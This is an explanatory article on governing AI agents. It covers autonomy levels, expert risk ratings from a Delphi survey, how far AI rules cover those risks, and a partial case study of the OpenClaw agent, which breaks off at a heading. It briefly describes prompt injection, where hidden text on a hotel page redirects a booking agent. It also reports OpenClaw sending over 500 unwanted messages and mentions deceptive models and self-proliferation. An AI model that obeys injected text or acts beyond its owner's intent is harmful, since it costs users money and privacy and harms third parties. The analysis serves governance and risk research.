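# Governance of AI agents: expert risk ratings and the rules that exist

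## What an AI agent is and what governing one involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human involvement. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a company database, a payment service or a terminal for running code. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots. Companies use them to write software, answer customers and move data between office systems. Governing agents means deciding who may give them which powers, who must monitor them, and who is responsible for any damage they cause.

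The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. The difference matters to anyone drafting a rule. A fixed script that calls a language model at one step and then files an expense claim arguably meets OpenAI's description, but it fails Anthropic's because a programmer chose every step in advance.

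Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used tests to decide what counted as an agent, rather than picking a definition. A product had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer and a choice of tools, handle loosely specified tasks, and work with at least moderate autonomy. They add that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

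### The working loop

A chatbot answers a message and leaves any further action to a person. An agent receives a goal, plans, calls a tool, and reads the result, then either repeats these steps or stops. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does harm when somebody acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can attack a website directly.

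For example, an employee asks an agent to get her to Lyon for a ten o'clock meeting, and back the next evening, for under €700. Her employer has connected the agent to her calendar, a flight search, a hotel site and a company card.

1. The goal arrives. Before anything runs, the employer can cap the card at €700 and withhold any tool the task does not need. The employee can add conditions of her own, such as a request to see every purchase over €200.
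2. The model writes a plan: check the calendar, search flights, compare hotels near the meeting, book, add the bookings to the calendar. If the product shows her the plan, she can correct it here.
3. The model requests a tool. A language model only produces output such as text, so the request is a short piece of text naming the tool and its inputs (a flight search, two cities, two dates), and the surrounding software runs it. Between the request and the run, that software can refuse the call or hold it until a person approves.
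4. The result comes back, and the model processes it before the next step. This is where outsiders can get in. A hotel page may carry hidden text telling the agent to book the dearest room or to send the calendar somewhere else, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Filters can screen the page, but a person will rarely have time to read everything the agent reads.
5. The agent goes round again or stops. The employee can halt it between rounds if the product has a stop control, and an auditor can read the log afterwards.

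Most of these rounds can be undone at no cost, but pressing a stop button a second after the agent buys a non-refundable ticket does not bring the money back. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions. It also prefers limits in software to limits in the agent's instructions. The model may misapply an instruction not to spend more than €700, or injected text may override it, but the cap on the card holds in both cases.

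Approving every tool call for a trip like this could mean dozens of requests, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. Its officials worry about alert fatigue and about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. They suggest tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't checking the requests. Shome and colleagues, whose study Lassiter and Bent cite, also found that some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

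### Autonomy, capability and access

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide it into five levels by the role left to the user, and Staufer and colleagues use the same levels in their index. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example.

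| Level | User's role | What the user does | The Lyon trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help | She searches for flights; the agent suggests search terms and summarises fares |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | She picks the flight while the agent compares hotels |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent asks whether she prefers an early start or a night away, then builds the trip |
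| L4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | The agent presents one itinerary and waits for a yes before paying |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the log, with an emergency off-switch as the only control | The tickets arrive by email |

One product can span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at L1. They place "deep research", in which the system works alone for a long stretch, at L3 to L5, though users may reach both through the same text box. Agents that operate a web browser mostly run at L4 or L5. Business agents often change level after setup. An employee sets one up at L1 or L2, and it later runs at L3 to L5 whenever a new email or a database change triggers it.

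Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can build any of the five versions of the Lyon agent from the same model and tools. Autonomy is therefore separate from capability (how well the system performs a task) and from access (which systems it can read or change). IMDA calls access "action-space", and Feng and colleagues call it "agency". In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unattended all day has high autonomy and almost no access.

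Separating these properties helps in assessing risk because they affect different parts of it. IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. More autonomy makes an agent less predictable, so failure becomes more likely. Failures are more severe when an agent can change records rather than only read them, handles sensitive data, or takes actions that can't be reversed. Contact with outside systems makes failures both more likely and more severe.

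Autonomy and capability are harder to separate when measuring them. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a task alone, then with a person who only approves, then with one who also advises, until the agent reaches a passing score. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But the help an agent needs depends on its capability, whereas their definition concerns how much involvement its designers built in. They also caution against relying on the difference between neighbouring levels. An L4 agent that can generate revenue once a user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as an L5 agent that needs no click.

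A small, error-prone model that can transfer money out of a company's bank account without human approval is an agent, while a model among the strongest in existence is not an agent if it runs in a chat window with no tools. The small model looks like the more urgent problem because any mistake becomes a loss at once, although the account balance limits the direct damage. The strong model can still contribute to harm, because a person can carry out what it only describes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks, includes deception, persuasion and weapons development in its category of dangerous capabilities. The strong model also becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a browser, with no change to the model itself.

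A rule for models above some level of capability would cover the first system but not the second, and a rule about permissions would do the reverse. Legislators have to choose what should trigger a legal duty, and no single threshold handles both cases well.

### Who can see and change what

The Lyon booking involves several parties. The model developer trained the language model. The agent developer connected it to tools, wrote its standing instructions and decided whether to build a stop button. The deployer, here the employer, put the agent to work and gave it access to the calendar and the card. The employee is the user. The hotel and a colleague named in the calendar are affected third parties.

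The model developer can retrain the model and knows many of its failure modes, but cannot foresee what each employer will connect to it. The agent developer controls the tools and the approval steps, but usually cannot inspect a model rented from another company. The employer sets permissions and spending limits and sees whatever the product logs. The employee knows the purpose of the trip best but may know nothing about the model's weaknesses. The hotel can block visitors to its own website but can do little else. It may not even learn that software made the booking, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied.

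Some companies fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, a business software company, offers an agent-building tool that runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to customers. Both companies have limited control over the outside tools their agents use.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single party has complete knowledge of the system. Companies keep some knowledge of risks confidential, and some companies do not realise they have created a risk. Other risks appear only when parts from different suppliers interact, so nobody could have warned of them. This is a problem for regulation, which normally holds people responsible for what they know and control. The term "deployer" also causes confusion, because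 Reed and colleagues use it for a firm in the middle of the supply chain that adapts a model, while EU law uses it for the organisation that uses the system.

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues said most of the responsibility should fall on developers of general-purpose models (which can do many kinds of task and serve as the base for other products) and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable.

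### Kinds of governance instrument

A binding rule is one that a public authority or a court can enforce. The most prominent example is the European Union's AI Act, under which a regulator can act against a company that breaks the rules even if nobody has been harmed. Voluntary frameworks, such as IMDA's guidance and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, create no enforceable obligation. Standards are technical specifications that industry and standards bodies agree on, covering for instance how an agent proves its identity to a website. Following them is usually optional unless a law or a customer's contract uses them to judge compliance. Liability applies after a loss has occurred, when a court decides who pays for it.

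Voluntary and binding rules overlap in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an EU code of practice for general-purpose models that is voluntary but gives developers detailed guidance on meeting binding duties. Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do whether or not they follow it, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A country with no statute about agents may therefore still have a good deal of law that applies to them.

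It is less certain how far liability reaches if, for example, the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine is not absolute, and depends on whether someone could have foreseen the failure and what precautions they took. They distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over. The employee chose Lyon as the destination but left the steps to the agent. The less foreseeable the wrong step, the weaker the case against her employer. An employer that set no limit on the card would find it harder to defend itself, and published guidance recommending such limits might then count as evidence of what a careful employer does.

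### Two meanings of "high risk"

An expert who rates a risk as high is judging how bad and how likely a type of harm is. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and may revise their own. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Experts also gave probabilities for the five years to late 2030. For dangerous capabilities, their average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% if organisations and governments took no additional AI-specific measures. This figure is based on the experts' judgement, and nobody can check it against a record of past catastrophes.

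In the EU, "high-risk AI system" is a legal category that depends on a system's intended use. A system can qualify by being a safety component of certain regulated products, by being such a product itself, or by being used in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. The category triggers most of the AI Act's substantive duties, which lawmakers have postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The Lyon agent falls outside the listed areas. The same agent would normally fall within them if it were used to rank university applicants, but moving it from L2 to L5 on travel bookings need not change its legal status.

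Experts rate several risks that could grow with autonomy as severe, and legislators have written few binding rules with agents in mind. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before today's kind of agent was in wide use. Severe ratings and few dedicated rules do not necessarily show a gap in governance, because rules written for other purposes may already cover agents, and a severe rating does not by itself show that a new rule would help. If there is a gap, how to narrow it depends on what explains it.

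## Expert risk ratings compared with what AI rules cover

Two kinds of evidence help show whether there is a gap between AI risks and the rules that cover them: how severe experts think the risks are, and how many of those risks existing rules address. The largest recent source on severity is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Two other projects have tried to score laws, standards and policies against a list of risks. None of these projects set out to measure agents, which is the main reason they are hard to compare.

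### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from 37 countries. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, approached people through professional networks, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and opened a public form for volunteers. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team could track responses from the 826 people reached by direct invitation or nomination, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Among participants who gave a type of employer, 45% worked at universities. Nine participants worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

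The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds. Some experts changed their minds between rounds. One had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to risks from interacting agents, but moved to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. The expert reasoned that students, teachers and administrators now all use AI tools, and that agents can combine students' data across platforms.

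The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters varies a good deal, from 163 for lack of transparency down to 34 for environmental harm. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. The levels for deaths and money look like this:

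| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and up |

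Spreading points across severity levels lets an expert record that a risk will probably do moderate damage but could go very badly. The expected severity is the average level, weighted by the points. In a worked example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, part of the study's online dashboard, someone puts 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its share of the points gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to an expected severity of 2.55. The chance of a catastrophic outcome is 5%, the share of points on the top level.

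The experts rated the risks twice, under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no AI-specific measures. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers.

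Under business as usual, experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. All three risks had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, so a ranking by average severity hides differences in how likely experts thought a catastrophic outcome was.

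Pragmatic mitigations lowered every rating, though none fell below 5%. The rating for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each rated at 12%. Inequality and unemployment was rated at 11%, as was power centralisation.

### What the ratings imply about agents

The study has no category called "AI agents" because its taxonomy sorts risks mainly by the kind of harm or failure, rather than the kind of system. If a scammer manipulated an agent into paying a fraudulent invoice, the incident would fall under fraud, or perhaps under security vulnerabilities, which include prompt injection. If an agent leaked a client's records, that would fall under loss of privacy. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Saeri and colleagues cite, covers threats ranging from algorithmic bias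 to catastrophic loss of control, and agents could contribute to either.

Three of the 24 categories come closest to what an agent adds to a chatbot.

- **Dangerous capabilities** (120 experts). The definition includes cyber-offence and self-proliferation, in which a system spreads copies of itself. Both are much more of a worry in a system with tools. But the 21.5% also covers persuasion and weapons development, for which a chat window may be enough.
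- **Misalignment** (125 experts), which means systems that act against the goals or values of people, especially those of their designers or users. The average probability of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% with pragmatic mitigations, so it was about 17% under business as usual.
- **Multi-agent risks** (109 experts). These arise when agents interact, and include collusion, conflict and failures that spread from one agent to the next. This is the category most clearly about agents, and it was not among the five with the highest average severity. With pragmatic mitigations its probability of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, because no risk fell below 5% and only the five listed above remained over 10%.

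Adding these up would not give a rating for agents, because the categories overlap, many of their scenarios need no agent, and some agent failures fall in the other 21 categories. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers advise against combining the separate probabilities into one figure. The result would depend on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the experts had the same few disasters in mind under different headings, the overall chance could be little higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The panel did not estimate the joint probability, and the data don't show where it would fall between those two figures.

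The written comments are more informative about agents than the numbers. One expert expected many narrow, "proto-agentic" systems, each optimising something like profit or the running of a power grid, to cause a lot of smaller economic and social damage, and put less weight on the extremes than someone picturing a single superintelligent system would. Another feared that society would rely so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. A third asked who could audit one or two hundred linked agents across three continents.

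One panellist described multi-agent systems as a catalyst for other risks rather than a separate problem, and argued that ordinary controls would handle much of it, with transparency addressing agents that invent their own languages and limits on deployed systems addressing coordinated cyberattacks. If that is right, multi-agent risks have a low profile in the ratings partly because experts counted the damage under cyberattacks or fraud. The case for rules specific to agents would also be weaker, because rules against the underlying harms would prevent much of the damage. This depends on whether interaction produces failures that nobody could find by examining each agent alone, such as a price war among agents that had each passed an audit.

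### How much weight the percentages can bear

Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". There are good reasons to think the ratings are too high. People who answer a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and some of the panel nominated themselves. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and nobody tested their knowledge of each risk. The 109 people who rated multi-agent risks, for example, had selected that topic from a list.

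Research on long-range forecasting has also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. These are not directly comparable, because one tournament set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, because a panel estimate of 20% and a platform estimate of 2% would meet it, and a government might reasonably respond to them quite differently.

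An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If four experts out of five put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the fifth put it at 67.5%, the average would be 21.5%, a figure none of them gave. The real estimates may be distributed differently, but the researchers report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and that they disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with some track record, such as cybercrime. The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, rather than the range of individual estimates. It also doesn't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong in the same direction.

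The severity scale also adds some noise to the ratings. It has no level for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts. The gap appeared when the team raised the catastrophic threshold after pilot tests, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The top level also combines harms that are hard to equate, a financial loss of $100 billion and the deaths of a million people, and the results don't show which one an expert had in mind. One panellist asked whether "harm" meant damage in absolute terms or compared with a world without AI. The answer could change the rating a lot for something like fraud, which would exist anyway.

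Some ratings may be too low. One expert rated misalignment high partly because the most advanced models might, by 2030, reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours. If models reach that level sooner, the expert's reasoning implies a higher rating than the one given in 2025.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's results page, says that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require mandatory measures. Neil Thompson, a co-author, made a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation when MIT Sloan announced the results. The comparison has some force even if the experts' estimates are much too high, since a 2% chance of a million deaths would still be alarming. But the paper uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and it warns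 that small changes in the wording of the scale could move individual risks across that line. The estimate for false information is 12.8%, with an interval that extends below the line to 8.9%.

The study gives even less help with choosing measures. Its results page lists enforceable rules among the implications that "experts point to", but the survey did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore a judgement about an unspecified package of measures. One expert may have imagined spending caps and stop buttons for agents, while another imagined international limits on computing power. The researchers cannot tell whether the risks with the biggest falls are easier to reduce, since a risk that starts high has more room to drop.

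### Who is exposed and who is expected to act

The panel also rated seven kinds of actor, from model developers to members of the public, on how vulnerable each is to every risk and how responsible each is for addressing it. Users and affected third parties received a median vulnerability rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all 24 risks, though affected third parties mostly scored only 2 or 3 on responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 on responsibility, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The developers scored 3 or 4 on vulnerability because they face lawsuits and damage to their reputation but seldom the direct harm.

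Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have the same split. In aviation, for example, passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, and manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability connect the two groups, but the researchers argue that comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing. The split becomes a problem when the responsible party gains from a risk that somebody else bears and has no legal reason to hold back. Peter Slattery, another of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that companies and governments have limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety because of competition.

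It is less clear how well this applies to agents. The researchers favour action at the level of the model, partly because one model can enable many harms and partly because deployers may act too late or on too small a scale to stop the worst of them. That makes sense when the harm is help with a biological weapon. But the employer in the Lyon example can prevent the most likely losses by capping spending on a company card, and the model developer doesn't know the card exists. A panellist who commented on unreliable systems took a similar view. This expert said that the deployer is primarily responsible for matching a system to a task, but that developers must explain clearly what their models can and cannot do, and currently do not.

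The experts also disagreed about infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data. The panel generally saw them as the least vulnerable actor and gave them comparatively little responsibility. One expert wanted to hold them highly responsible for multi-agent risks, because many agents reach their tools by sending requests over these companies' networks, and the companies could be pressed to require authentication for sensitive requests. Others presumably thought the providers' role was too remote from the harm. Saeri and colleagues use this question as their example of a dispute that more data would not settle, because it depends on how much blame to assign to a distant cause.

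The survey also used a single responsibility score to cover who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. With AI agents, these can easily be different parties. For example, a company that rents out servers may be able to cut off a misbehaving agent without having any duty to watch for one. A legislator deciding where to place a duty would need a separate answer to each question.

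### Coverage counted by document

MIT also publishes a map of how AI governance documents cover the same 24 risks as the Delphi study. The documents come from AGORA, a dataset compiled by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It contains about 1,000 AI laws, bills, standards and policies. The researchers used a large language model to score how well each document covers each risk, then counted the documents that cover each risk.

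More documents cover security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency than any other risks. The five risks covered by the fewest documents are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, power centralisation and environmental harm. MIT suggests the pattern may reflect how mature a topic is, whether legal and technical tools for it already exist, and how directly it relates to ideas regulators know.

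The corpus limits what anyone can conclude from this comparison. Most of the documents are US government proposals in English, and most of those are federal. They are a poor guide to the rules that bind a company in Paris or Singapore, and not a very good one to the rules that bind a company in Texas. The overall ranking counts a draft bill the same as a statute in force, although the interactive chart has a filter for enacted texts. A single well-drafted law might also do more to address a risk than fifty bills that mention it.

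Scoring by language model introduces a different kind of error. MIT found that the model tended to score documents as covering a risk when they merely contained language about governance. This may partly explain why "governance failure" ranks so high, since almost any document in such a collection discusses oversight and regulation. Multi-agent risks rank near the bottom despite this tendency to overstate coverage, so a more careful reading would probably not find much overlooked text about them.

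Some relevant rules might use other words, however. A duty to test a system before release, or to report serious incidents, would apply to a group of interacting agents even if its drafters had never thought of one. It is hard to tell from a ranking whether the method counts general duties like these. The map is good evidence that these documents seldom mention interacting agents, but weaker evidence that their rules would not cover such agents.

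### Coverage scored by instrument

A different approach is to take fewer documents and read them more closely. In 2026 one analyst scored 21 prominent instruments against 29 risk subcategories, grouped into eight domains. The instruments include the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Bletchley Declaration (a 2023 statement by governments) and the safety frameworks of three AI companies. The scores run from 0 to 3:

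- 0: the instrument does not mention the risk.
- 1: it acknowledges the risk, for example in a preamble, but has no working provisions.
- 2: it contains specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices.
- 3: it backs such provisions with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

The average score across all 609 combinations of instrument and subcategory is 0.64. When the scores are grouped by domain, 58% are 0 (no mention of the risk) and 30% are 1 (acknowledgement only). Only 2% are 3, almost all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Alignment and control has the highest domain average, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks have the lowest, at 0.30.

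The company frameworks cover some risks better than the EU AI Act does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both average 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scores 2.0 on security and conflict. The EU AI Act scores 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict. On economic and systemic risks, however, Anthropic's policy scores only 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework 0.0. According to the analyst, companies write detailed provisions where safety also serves their business and leave out risks to which they contribute, such as market concentration.

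The comparison with the EU AI Act needs care because the scale combines how detailed a provision is with whether anyone can enforce it. A law with enforceable rules on half the subcategories in a domain and no provisions on the rest would average 1.5, while a company policy with unenforceable provisions on every subcategory would average 2.0, even though the company could rewrite it next month. Which protects people better depends on which risks the law omits, and the averages do not show that.

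The overall average of 0.64 has a related weakness, because none of the 21 instruments was designed to cover all 29 risks. We should therefore expect most combinations of instrument and risk to score low even in a well-governed world. If one binding law covered a risk completely, scoring 3, and the other 20 instruments didn't address it, the risk would average 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, and look almost entirely neglected. A more useful number would be the best score among the instruments that apply to a given company in a given country. A low average still shows that few institutions have addressed a risk, which matters if the one law that covers it applies only in Europe.

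All the scores are one analyst's judgement. The analyst published the excerpts and reasoning behind them so others can check them, and scored only what a text requires, not what it implies. This lowers the scores, whereas the errors in the MIT map raise its coverage figures. Economic risks still come out poorly covered under both methods, and that agreement is mildly reassuring.

The matrix is less informative about agents than its author suggests. The author found that autonomous agents did not fit cleanly into any of the 29 subcategories, and took this as a sign that the instruments do not recognise agents as a distinct risk. It could equally mean that the list needs a subcategory for agents. Without one, the matrix has no score for them. The closest finding is that "autonomous escalation protocols" and monitoring for deceptive models are among 11 subcategories with almost no coverage in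 any instrument. The author also writes that no existing instrument deals coherently with agents acting unsupervised. That is overstated if voluntary guidance counts, as it does elsewhere in the matrix, because Singapore's IMDA wrote a framework devoted to the subject.

### Ratings beside coverage

The Delphi study and the governance map share a taxonomy, so their results line up directly. The domains of the matrix only roughly correspond.

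| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Documents covering it | Closest score in the matrix (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Neither in the top five nor in the bottom five | 0.73 (security and conflict) |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Neither in the top five nor in the bottom five | 1.04 (alignment and control) |
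| Multi-agent risks | Over 5% | 5% to 10% | Among the five fewest | None |
| Security vulnerabilities | Over 5% | 5% to 10% | Among the five most | No clear match |

The risks that experts rate highest in the table are not consistently the ones with the least coverage. Dangerous capabilities and misalignment have high ratings and middling coverage. Multi-agent risks have very low coverage, but experts did not place them among the most severe. The clearest mismatch is power centralisation, which experts put at 18% under business as usual and 11% with mitigations. It is also among the five risks with the fewest documents. That risk is mainly about who owns powerful AI systems, and rules for agents would do little to change it.

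Security vulnerabilities show the opposite pattern, with many documents covering them but an expert rating outside the top five. This category matters for agents because it includes prompt injection. A company worried that a hotel page might hijack its booking agent will find a lot of official text on the security of AI systems, but a count of documents doesn't show whether that text is useful for an agent with a company card.

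Attention to security also has limits. In TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a member of the Delphi panel and co-founder of the AI governance firm Trustible, gives the example of hiring. Even if a model resists prompt injection and leaks no data, it may still be wrong to upload a pile of CVs and ask it whom to hire. The same applies to an agent that sends the rejection letters itself, because applicants can lose their chance of a job even when the system works as its security team intended.

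The comparison therefore supports a fairly narrow claim about interacting agents. Experts think the risks from them could be catastrophic, with a probability that stays above 5% even if governments and companies make reasonable efforts, and AI policy documents, at least in the United States, contain little about these risks. There is no direct rating or count for single agents. The high rating for dangerous capabilities may well point to a wider gap, if tools and autonomy are what make those capabilities dangerous, but the study can't confirm this because the panel did not rate the same capabilities with and without tools.

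In a stronger test, experts would rate one system at several levels of autonomy and access, and researchers would count the enforceable duties that apply at each level in a particular country. The count would have to include laws that aren't specific to AI. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, for example, the customer would probably turn first to contract, negligence or payment services law, but both the map and the matrix concentrate on documents about AI.

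## OpenClaw: the risks of an agent with access to a user's computer

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project. It became known as Clawdbot and took its current name in late January 2026 after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised trademark concerns. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and a foundation now looks after the software.

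The experts in the Delphi study did not rate single agents, so the case for treating agents as a separate risk depends on how they fail in practice. OpenClaw is a useful example because it can do almost anything on a computer that its owner can, and both its critics and its developers have written about its failures in detail.

### How it runs and what it can reach

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) examined the March 2026 version of OpenClaw in *ASTELD*. A single program runs continuously in the background. When the owner sends a message, the program passes it to a language model, which can be Claude, GPT, Gemini or a model on the same machine. The usual loop of tool calls then runs until the model finishes or the owner steps in. The default settings do not limit the number of steps.

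According to OpenClaw's official *Security trust model* documentation, the agent can run any command, read and write files, use the network, and message anyone if the owner has connected a messaging account. It has the full privileges of the owner's login, so even an ordinary installation can delete personal files such as family photographs.

OpenClaw also keeps a memory between sessions in plain text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and boundaries, and MEMORY.md stores what the agent has learned. The program gives both files to the model at startup. ClawDocs, a guide to the software, warns that the model will usually follow a rule in SOUL.md such as "never make purchases without approval", but that enforcing it requires separate approval and tool settings. This is the same distinction IMDA draws between an instruction and a cap on the company card.

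OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are packages of instructions and code that let the agent do new tasks. Most people get them from ClawHub, an online marketplace that listed more than 40,000 skills by April 2026.

OpenClaw spread very fast. Its page on GitHub, where programmers share code, collected 60,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) in four days and more than 360,000 by late April, though stars measure curiosity better than use. Li and colleagues also report three million monthly users and 500,000 running copies, figures they took from other sources. They give the same 500,000 for copies that were reachable from the internet. The two 500,000 figures are unlikely to both be right, since that would mean almost nobody ran the software privately. Large organisations have been warier. Li and colleagues counted no customers among the 500 largest US companies, although Steinberger says that companies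 run it in production. In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use at state agencies and banks.

### Errors over long tasks

An agent working through a long task has many chances to go wrong. If a task has *n* independent steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, then the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten, to 0.1% per step, raises that to about 90%.

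Both assumptions are strong. Independence means that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the next, but real errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the goal at the start may get every later step wrong. In an extreme case, one task in a hundred fails at every step and the other ninety-nine never fail. Average reliability per step is still 99%, yet 99% of tasks succeed. The average is still one error per task, but all the errors fall in one user's task. Clustering makes failed tasks rarer than the formula suggests, and worse when they happen.

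The formula also assumes that no error can be repaired, but an agent reads the result of each action and may detect that a command failed and try again. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, each step's effective success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the hundred-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. If five of the hundred steps are irreversible and the agent can fix every error in the others, the task succeeds about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). A person who checked those five steps well would remove most of the remaining risk, which is a good argument for IMDA's advice to require approval before irreversible actions rather than before every action.

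In one reported case, OpenClaw seems to have made a cluster of errors. A software engineer named Boyd gave it access to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and other contacts, according to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. MEXC is a weak source, but the report is plausible because OpenClaw has no default limit on how many steps it takes. A chatbot on the same model makes mistakes too, but somebody usually reads each answer before anything else happens, and would probably have stopped at the second odd message.

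### Irreversible actions and unwanted means

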